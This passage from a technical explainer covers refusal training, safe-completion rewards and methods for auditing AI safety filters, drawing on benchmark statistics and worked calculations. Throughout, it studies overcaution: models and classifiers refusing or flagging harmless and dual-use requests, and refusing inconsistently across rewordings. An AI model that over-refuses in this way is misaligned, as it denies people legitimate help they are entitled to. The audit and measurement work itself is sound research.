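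Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly on cases of a problem when the problem is narrow, such as a weakness to one jailbreak. A developer could reasonably do the same for a single prohibited technique, but this is less suitable when the technique is only one example of a wider danger that the model should recognise.

General documents can also change what a model learns from specific examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. If refusals work the same way, two developers could train on the same examples of refusing, and one model could learn a broader category than the other.

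OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI affected its behaviour in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored similarly to models trained on documents about misaligned AI. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models, documents and later training, any of which could explain the disagreement.

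In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) also wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*Refuse without Refusal*, cited by Joad and colleagues, found that training on the reasons for refusing, instead of stock refusal sentences, reduced wrong refusals without making the model less safe. Explaining the reason in each training example therefore seems worth trying, but the developer still has to test the model on subjects the examples don't cover.

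### Judging the answer instead of the request

All the refusal training described so far sorts requests into those the model should answer and those it should refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI argue that this works badly for dual-use subjects, where a general answer may be harmless but a detailed one dangerous. They describe a method that evaluates the model's answer instead of sorting the request. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5.

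"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" illustrates the problem by comparing two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had ordinary refusal training, answered the first in full and refused the second. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the first, but it referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

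The method teaches the model three kinds of response. It can answer directly, give general information that stays within the safety rules, or refuse with a brief reason and a safer alternative. Reinforcement learning then scores each response:

**reward = helpfulness × safety**

Both scores are between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, the responses to a dual-use question might compare like this:

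| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer that slightly breaks the rules | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general overview gets the highest reward here, so training encourages the model to help as far as it safely can. But multiplying the scores doesn't make safety an absolute limit. If the detailed answer had a safety score of 0.7 instead of 0.5, its reward would be 0.63, which is higher than the overview's. For subjects where even a small violation could be disastrous, the developer has to make sure such violations get a very low safety score.

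#### The categories remain

Safe-completion training still needs categories. Every safety-related request in the training data belongs to one, such as "privacy" or "illicit wrongdoing", and each category has written rules for which answers are safe. These rules describe a different kind of boundary from those used in refusal training.

OpenAI's earlier rules on wrongdoing prohibited requests that sought advice or instructions, or came too close to doing so. Under the new rules, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The factors are step-by-step guidance, help with fixing problems, disclosure of sensitive data and help with ideas. For example, the model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms, but not give targeted, practical help with stealing a car.

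This allows a category to cover a wide subject without blocking all of it. It also avoids part of the mismatch described earlier, where labels on requests often disagreed with labels on the resulting exchanges. But someone still has to decide how much detail is too much, and the limit will differ between car theft and virology.

The user's intent still matters. Under the rules, if someone says they want to blow up a building, the model must refuse to give them even general information that it could give to anyone else.

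#### What OpenAI tested

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data, but one learned to refuse and the other learned to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, though those models differ in many other ways.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about wrongdoing. Each model responded to every request four times. An AI model judged whether each response was safe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also classified the requests as harmless, dual-use or malicious.

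In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for harmless and malicious requests. This is strong evidence that the change in training caused the improvement, because the researchers held so much else constant. Across their comparisons, the remaining unsafe answers were also less severe, and the safe answers were substantially more helpful.

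The helpfulness scores are harder to interpret because they include only responses that the judge considered safe, so each model's average may cover a different set of requests. The judge also tended to call some dual-use requests malicious, so the dual-use and malicious groups are not cleanly separated.

Judging the answer doesn't identify the person asking, so a licensed fireworks technician would get the same cautious response from GPT-5 as everyone else and would have to find the figures elsewhere. The training also scores one request and one final response at a time, so it may miss harm that someone assembles from several individually harmless answers.

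A developer can improve refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that does this by adjusting the model's activations so that its responses explain the refusal and suggest constructive alternatives. This suits categories where even a general answer would be too risky. Someone with a legitimate purpose gets a better response, but if the category is too broad, they still don't get an answer to their original question.

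## Auditing whether the categories are at the right level

A filter that blocks too many harmless requests may have a category that is too broad. It may also have a badly chosen threshold, or training data with no harmless examples close to the harmful ones. An audit should tell these causes apart before anyone rewrites the taxonomy. A sensible order is:

1. Sample real traffic, including requests that the filter let through.
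2. Measure the false positive and false negative rates for each category.
3. Test matched pairs.
4. Test several wordings of the same request.
5. Test subcategories that the training data didn't include.
6. Have people review the cases where the filter and the answer key disagree.
7. Decide whether the fault lies in scope, subdivision, threshold or data.

### Sampling real traffic

Specially written test conversations can make a filter look better than it is. GAVEL, for example, flagged ordinary chatbot conversations far more often than the test ones. Auditors also have to read some of the requests that got through, because a count of blocked requests, such as the 85% cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks, can't show how much harm a filter misses.

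A simple random sample of the requests a filter lets through will contain very few harmful ones. In the earlier invented example, the narrow filter let through 998,000 requests, 300 of them harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.3 harmful requests on average. It is better to sample more heavily where harm is likely, such as among requests that scored just below the threshold, and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards.

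Suppose a filter lets through 1,000,000 requests, and 10,000 of them have fairly high scores. Reviewers read 1,000 of those and find 100 harmful ones. They also read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find one. Each request in the first sample represents 10 requests, and each in the second represents 990:

**estimated misses = (100 × 10) + (1 × 990) = 1,990**

The estimated 1,990 misses are about 0.2% of the requests the filter let through. Dividing the 101 harmful requests by the 2,000 that reviewers read would give 5%, which is 25 times too high. If a similar review suggests that the filter correctly blocked 3,000 harmful requests, its false negative rate is 1,990 / 4,990, or about 40%. This estimate is rough because half of the estimated misses are extrapolated from a single harmful request in the second sample. If reviewers had found none in that sample, the estimate would be 1,000 misses,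 and if they had found two, it would be 2,980.

### Error rates for each category

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much classifiers' performance varies between categories in *POLY-GUARD*. They collected more than 400 risk categories from over 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. They generated more than 100,000 harmful and harmless examples and ran 19 classifiers on them.

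On categories from Instagram's rules, the classifiers' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Llama Guard also improved unevenly between versions. From the first version to the fourth, its average F1 on these rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and its F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But an operator who looked only at the average would miss that F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

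A classifier can score low on a subject because it wasn't designed to cover it. One of OpenAI's moderation services scored 0 on both finance and law, which suggests that those subjects were outside its scope. An operator who wants to filter financial fraud would need to choose another classifier or widen the category rather than adjust the threshold.

F1 can also hide a useless classifier. Half of the examples in Kang and colleagues' evaluation are harmful, so a classifier that tossed a coin would have an F1 of about 0.5. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.485, and one with eight times as many parameters averaged 0.423. Kang and colleagues take this difference as evidence that a larger model isn't always better, though both versions scored below the coin toss.

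Working back from the published scores for messaging apps gives the two error rates:

| Classifier | F1 | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.467 | 44% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.612 | 49% | 12% |

The smaller classifier flagged harmless messages as often as harmful ones. By the same calculation, the larger one also did no better than chance on financial content. An auditor should therefore report both error rates for every category, not only F1.

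### How many test items each category needs

If a filter has a true error rate of p, the probability that it makes no errors on n independent test items is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, we set this probability to 5%:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If 300 tests produce no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. One error raises that limit to about 1.6%.

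The number of items grows quickly with the number of categories. These totals use HaloGuard's numbers of policies, categories and subcategories:

| Number of categories | Items to limit one error rate to 1% | Items to limit both error rates to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 13,800 | 27,600 |
| 490 | 147,000 | 294,000 |
| 2,940 | 882,000 | 1,764,000 |

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports a final test set of 10,451 examples, fewer than four per subcategory. Even if a subcategory had four examples and the classifier got them all right, its true error rate there could be as high as 53%. The examples must also be independent, so 300 rewordings of ten requests provide much less evidence than 300 different requests.

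An auditor may not need such a precise figure for every subcategory, because they can pool the results. HaloGuard has an average of 64 subcategories per policy, so ten items from each would give 640 per policy. If the classifier made no errors on those 640 items, its average error rate for the policy would probably be below 0.5%. The test would also probably reveal a badly broken subcategory. If the classifier missed 30% of one kind of harm, it would have only a 3% chance of getting all ten items right, but if it missed 10%, the chance would be 35%.

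Pooling can also improve the estimate for each subcategory. Suppose a classifier misses 2 of 10 items in one subcategory and 5% of items across the whole policy. The auditor could add 20 hypothetical items to the subcategory at the policy-wide rate, so that one of them is a miss. The estimated miss rate for the subcategory is then 3 / 30, or 10%, instead of 20%. This keeps the auditor from overreacting to a few chance misses, but it understates the problem if the classifier does perform much worse on that subcategory.

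Another reply is to concentrate testing where a miss would do the most harm. With 13,800 items, an auditor could test 300 from each of the 20 most dangerous subcategories and still have about 170 for each of the 46 policies. Finding no errors in 170 items would put an upper limit of about 1.8% on the error rate, which is probably good enough for less harmful subjects such as shoplifting. This seems better than testing every subcategory equally, provided that the auditor chooses the dangerous ones before seeing the results.

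### Matched pairs and the older test sets

An auditor can test whether a filter recognises harm or only the topic by using matched pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic. Error rates on real traffic don't show this difference. The auditor should count a pair as correct only if the filter gets both requests right. A filter that flags everything then scores 0%, whereas it would score 50% if each request counted separately.

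Early tests of overrefusal used a looser version of this idea. XSTest, published in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in harmful ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts. A language model produced them by rewriting harmful prompts until AI moderators judged the results harmless, so some labels may reflect the moderators' mistakes.

SORRY-Bench tests whether models refuse harmful requests. It divides 450 instructions into 45 fine categories, which helps to show roughly where a model is weak. But each category has only ten instructions, so a model that refused all ten could still answer up to 26% of such requests. SORRY-Bench also includes 9,000 variations in wording and language, but these come from the same 450 instructions, so they don't add new requests to any category.

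XSTest is still in use. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes it in a comparison of recent text classifiers, and reports the share of unsafe content they catch separately from the share of safe content they allow. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which supplied several of the classifiers.

With its filters off, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of Anthropic's simple harmless requests, so such requests may no longer be a hard test for chat models. Dual-use requests are harder. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

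Each response received a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, and unsafe responses received 0. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the average for all models was 0.42. Malicious requests lower these figures because a safe response to them often can't be very helpful. On dual-use requests alone, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.63 and the average for all models was 0.48.

Uppaal and colleagues also counted how often a model responded safely to all three versions of a task. Models with similar average safety could differ a lot on this measure, because one model's failures might be concentrated in a few tasks while another's were spread across many. Models were less consistently safe when asked to explain something or solve a problem than when asked for a plan. A taxonomy based only on subject would hide that difference, so an auditor should also break down the results by the kind of help requested.

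GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped check the prompts and graded the responses. Both models were also tested, so small differences in their favour are weak evidence that they performed better.

### A model that accepts one wording and refuses another

*When Safety Blocks Sense* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, December 2025) introduced the term "semantic confusion" for when a model accepts one wording of a request but refuses another with the same meaning. An overall refusal rate can't measure this inconsistency.

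Suppose two models each receive 200 harmless requests, with each request worded five ways, for a total of 1,000 prompts. One model refuses all five wordings of 10 requests. The other refuses just one wording of each of 50 requests. Both refuse 5% of the prompts, but the first is consistent across wordings and the second is inconsistent on a quarter of the requests. The first may have a category that covers ten subjects it shouldn't, while the second is reacting to wording.

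Anonto and colleagues generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two other overrefusal collections. Automatic checks removed rewordings that seemed to change the meaning or that barely changed the wording, leaving about 10,700 prompts.

For every prompt that a model refused, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that it had accepted. They compared the refused prompt with each of the five in three ways:

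- Drift measures how much the model's representations of the two prompts' tokens differ.
- Probability shift measures how much the model's predicted probabilities for the tokens differ.
- Perplexity contrast measures how much more surprising the model finds one prompt than the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They combined these into a score:

**confusion score = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast**

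A refused prompt's confusion index is the average of the five scores. For the whole model, the researchers report the average index, the confusion rate (the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75) and the confusion depth (the standard deviation of the index).

In an invented example, one accepted prompt has a drift of 0.6, a probability shift of 0.5 and a perplexity contrast of 0.9, so its confusion score is 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.74. If the other four scores are 0.84, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.79, the refused prompt has an index of 0.77 and counts as confused. If the model refused three more prompts, with indexes of 0.79, 0.70 and 0.66, the model's average index is 0.73, its confusion rate is 50% and its confusion depth is about 0.05.

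The models tested are now old, but the results show how little a refusal rate reveals:

| Model | Prompts refused | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500. About 204 of Mistral's refusals counted as confused, but only 2 of Qwen's.

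That hundredfold gap exaggerates the difference between the two models. Their average indexes differ by only about 10%, but the 0.75 threshold is just above Mistral's average and far above Qwen's. For two separate safety classifiers, the researchers used a threshold of 0.60, and every refusal counted as confused. At that threshold, most of Qwen's refusals would probably count as confused too.

A high score also may not always indicate a contradiction. The score rises when the model processes two prompts more differently, which could happen because they differ in meaning, and the five accepted prompts don't have to be rewordings of the refused one. For most audits, it would be simpler to have people check that sets of prompts match in meaning, then count how many of those sets receive mixed verdicts.

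Anonto and colleagues also found that 59% of Mistral's refusals of low-risk, closely matching rewordings were confused (19 of 32), compared with 28% of its refusals of rewordings that sounded riskier (5 of 18). This could mean that Mistral refuses more consistently when the wording sounds dangerous, but the samples are small.

Tests of whether rewording changes a classifier's verdict also need to report its ordinary error rates. When Pinneri and Louizos trained classifiers to give every paraphrase the average score of its set, the verdicts became more consistent but less accurate, because the classifiers moved towards calling everything safe. Training with a target that usually leaned towards the less safe scores in the set made the classifiers more consistent and improved accuracy for most of them.

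The direction in which verdicts flip also matters. Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrasing flipped many "unsafe" verdicts but less than 1% of confident "safe" verdicts. A small language model wrote and checked the paraphrases, so it may have softened some of the harmful answers. An auditor should include a control to estimate how many flips the rewording did not cause. With such a control, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that English paraphrases added at most 1.4 percentage points to the share of verdicts that flipped.

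### Subcategories that training left out

A filter that handles new wordings well may still fail on a new kind of harm. A developer can test this by training a filter without one subcategory, as in the arson experiment suggested for HaloGuard, and comparing it with the original at the same false positive rate.

The developer has to remove the subcategory's harmless examples as well as its harmful ones. If the developer removed the harmful arson requests but kept the questions about fire investigation, every mention of an accelerant in the training data would be harmless. The filter would learn that accelerants are safe, and its generalisation would look worse in the test than it really is.

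Suppose the original filter misses 5% of arson requests. If a version retrained without arson examples misses 12%, it has learned something about violence that also applies to arson. If it misses 60%, the developer should assume that it would miss requests in other omitted subcategories just as often, and should use a fine taxonomy to check that the training data covers them all.

An outside auditor usually can't retrain the filter and may not know what was in its training data. The next best option is to test the filter with requests about harms that became known after its release, or with categories from another organisation's policies, as Kang and colleagues did. Poor results would show a gap, but not whether missing data or a narrower policy caused it.

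### When the filter and the answer key disagree

Some apparent classifier errors come from mislabelled test data. HaloGuard's developers attributed most of its apparent misses to harmless prompts that the test sets had labelled harmful.

*CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system that judges content against written policies, and reports labeling mistakes in the opposite direction. The developers reviewed cases where the system had flagged content labeled safe, and changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system's reasoning. They report changing 14.7% of labels for BeaverTails and 14.4% for ToxicChat, which was also one of HaloGuard's test collections.

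Public test sets may contain both kinds of mistake, but a review that starts from the cases where one filter disagrees with the answer key will tend to find mistakes whose correction raises that filter's score. An auditor should also review a random sample of cases where the filter and the answer key agree, since both may be wrong.

Reviewers should judge each example before they see any proposed answer. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test for image classifiers, reports that people who judged the images without seeing the answer key agreed with it 88% to 90% of the time. When annotators saw the key and judged whether its answers were reasonable, they accepted 95%. Some of the blind reviewers' disagreements were probably their own mistakes, but people may also accept a doubtful answer more easily once they have seen it.

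#### Policy mismatch or error

A filter makes an error when it breaks its operator's policy. If it follows that policy but the answer key follows a different one, the disagreement is a policy mismatch. For example, HaloGuard's policy covers requests for harmful help, so the classifier gives a low score to a user who only insults it. On a test of abusive language, that low score would be a miss, and HaloGuard's developers excluded one such test for this reason.

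The comparison by Artificial Analysis may include mismatches too. Some classifiers need the operator to supply a policy, so Artificial Analysis wrote broad ones and scored the results against three datasets labeled using other people's definitions. Where those definitions differ from the policy, a classifier could lose points even if it followed the policy perfectly.

To tell a mismatch from an error, reviewers can judge each disputed item under both written policies. Suppose the filter says "safe" and the answer key says "harmful":

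| Reviewers, using the operator's policy | Reviewers, using the test's policy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | The filter made an error |
| Safe | Harmful | The policies differ |
| Safe | Safe | The answer key is wrong |
| Harmful | Safe | The filter and the answer key are both wrong |

Reviewers should also judge whether the system ought to have answered the request, regardless of either policy. If the filter followed the operator's policy but most reviewers think the system should have answered, the policy is probably too broad.

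#### When reviewers disagree with one another

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons why annotators give different labels. They may have misunderstood the task, which calls for better instructions. The policy may be ambiguous, which calls for a clearer policy. Or the annotators may hold different values, which calls for a discussion about whose judgement should count. Taking a majority vote treats all three the same way.

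One study fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels to show which features of a text lead that person to call it unsafe. It covered 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some annotators marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. Retraining the first group makes sense, but the second group had found a gap in the policy, because the instructions didn't clearly address changing the subject.

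Using AI models as reviewers doesn't remove the problem. Oesterling and colleagues tested five models, and each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the labels for questions about drugs and weapons.

Other mistakes come from how people build a test. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds three common sources in general AI benchmarks: labels based on how an item was made instead of what it says, errors copied from older collections, and questions with no single right answer. Safety tests can have all three problems. For example, a prompt generated to be "harmful" may keep that label even if the model wrote something innocent.

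#### Sorting refusals by reason

An auditor of a refusal-trained model also has to check whether a refusal is about safety at all. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories in two groups. "Should not" refusals include those based on privacy, law or dangerous information. "Cannot" refusals include those where the model lacks a skill, needs more context or can't produce the requested kind of output. Changing a safety category won't fix a "cannot" refusal.

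The categories are hard to apply consistently. Four people labelled 501 refusals, and their agreement with the majority ranged from 0.50 to 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All four chose the same single category in only about 27% of cases. The researchers had selected unusual refusals, so ordinary ones may be easier to label. They also allowed several labels for each refusal, because a request can be both improper and impossible.

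Annotators disagreed most about categories that overlapped with others. When "information hazards" was the most common label for a refusal, it made up only 42% of the labels, compared with 78% for sexual, violent or offensive content. Many refusals also gave no clear reason, so annotators had to guess it from the request. Operators can avoid much of this guessing by recording which filter and category blocked each request.

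### From symptom to cause

The auditor can now compare the results. Several symptoms may appear together, and the auditor should check each likely cause below before anyone makes a change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The filter follows its definition, but reviewers think it should have answered | Scope too wide | Rewrite the definition and relabel a sample |
| Serious harm gets through because no definition covers it | Scope too narrow | Ask reviewers whether any existing category should include it |
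| One kind of harm has far more misses than the rest of its category | Subdivision too coarse, or too little data | Try a separate threshold, then more examples |
| Reviewers confuse neighbouring categories but agree on what is harmful | Subdivision too fine | Merge the labels and compare the verdicts |
| Harmful and harmless scores are far apart, but one error rate is too high | Threshold | Calculate both error rates at other thresholds |
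| The filter flags both halves of most matched pairs, with similar scores | Data lacks close harmless examples | Add matched pairs and retrain |
| Equivalent wordings get different verdicts | Data lacks variety, or scores are close to the threshold | See how far the scores move |
| The filter does well on written tests but flags a lot of ordinary traffic | Data lacks ordinary harmless examples | Add real or realistic conversations |
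| The filter misses harm only in long conversations | How the system reads or combines text | Test the same request on its own |
| Most "errors" disappear under the operator's own policy | Policy mismatch | Use a test that follows that policy |

The threshold is worth checking first because this requires no new labels or training. If some threshold brings both error rates within the operator's limits, the operator can use it and leave the category unchanged. If none does, moving the threshold will only trade one kind of error for the other.

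A filter can block harmless requests about a sensitive subject because its category is too broad or because its training data is flawed. The written definition helps show which is the cause. If the definition allows questions about fire investigation but the filter blocks them, the training data is the more likely cause. If the definition prohibits those questions, the category is too broad, and more training on the same definition will only make the filter block them more reliably.

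Splitting a category is harder to test because developers often add training examples at the same time, so they should compare the old and new labels on the same examples and at the same false positive rate. The final comparison needs test items that nobody used to diagnose the problem or choose the thresholds, because a filter adjusted to fix particular mistakes will almost always do better on those mistakes.
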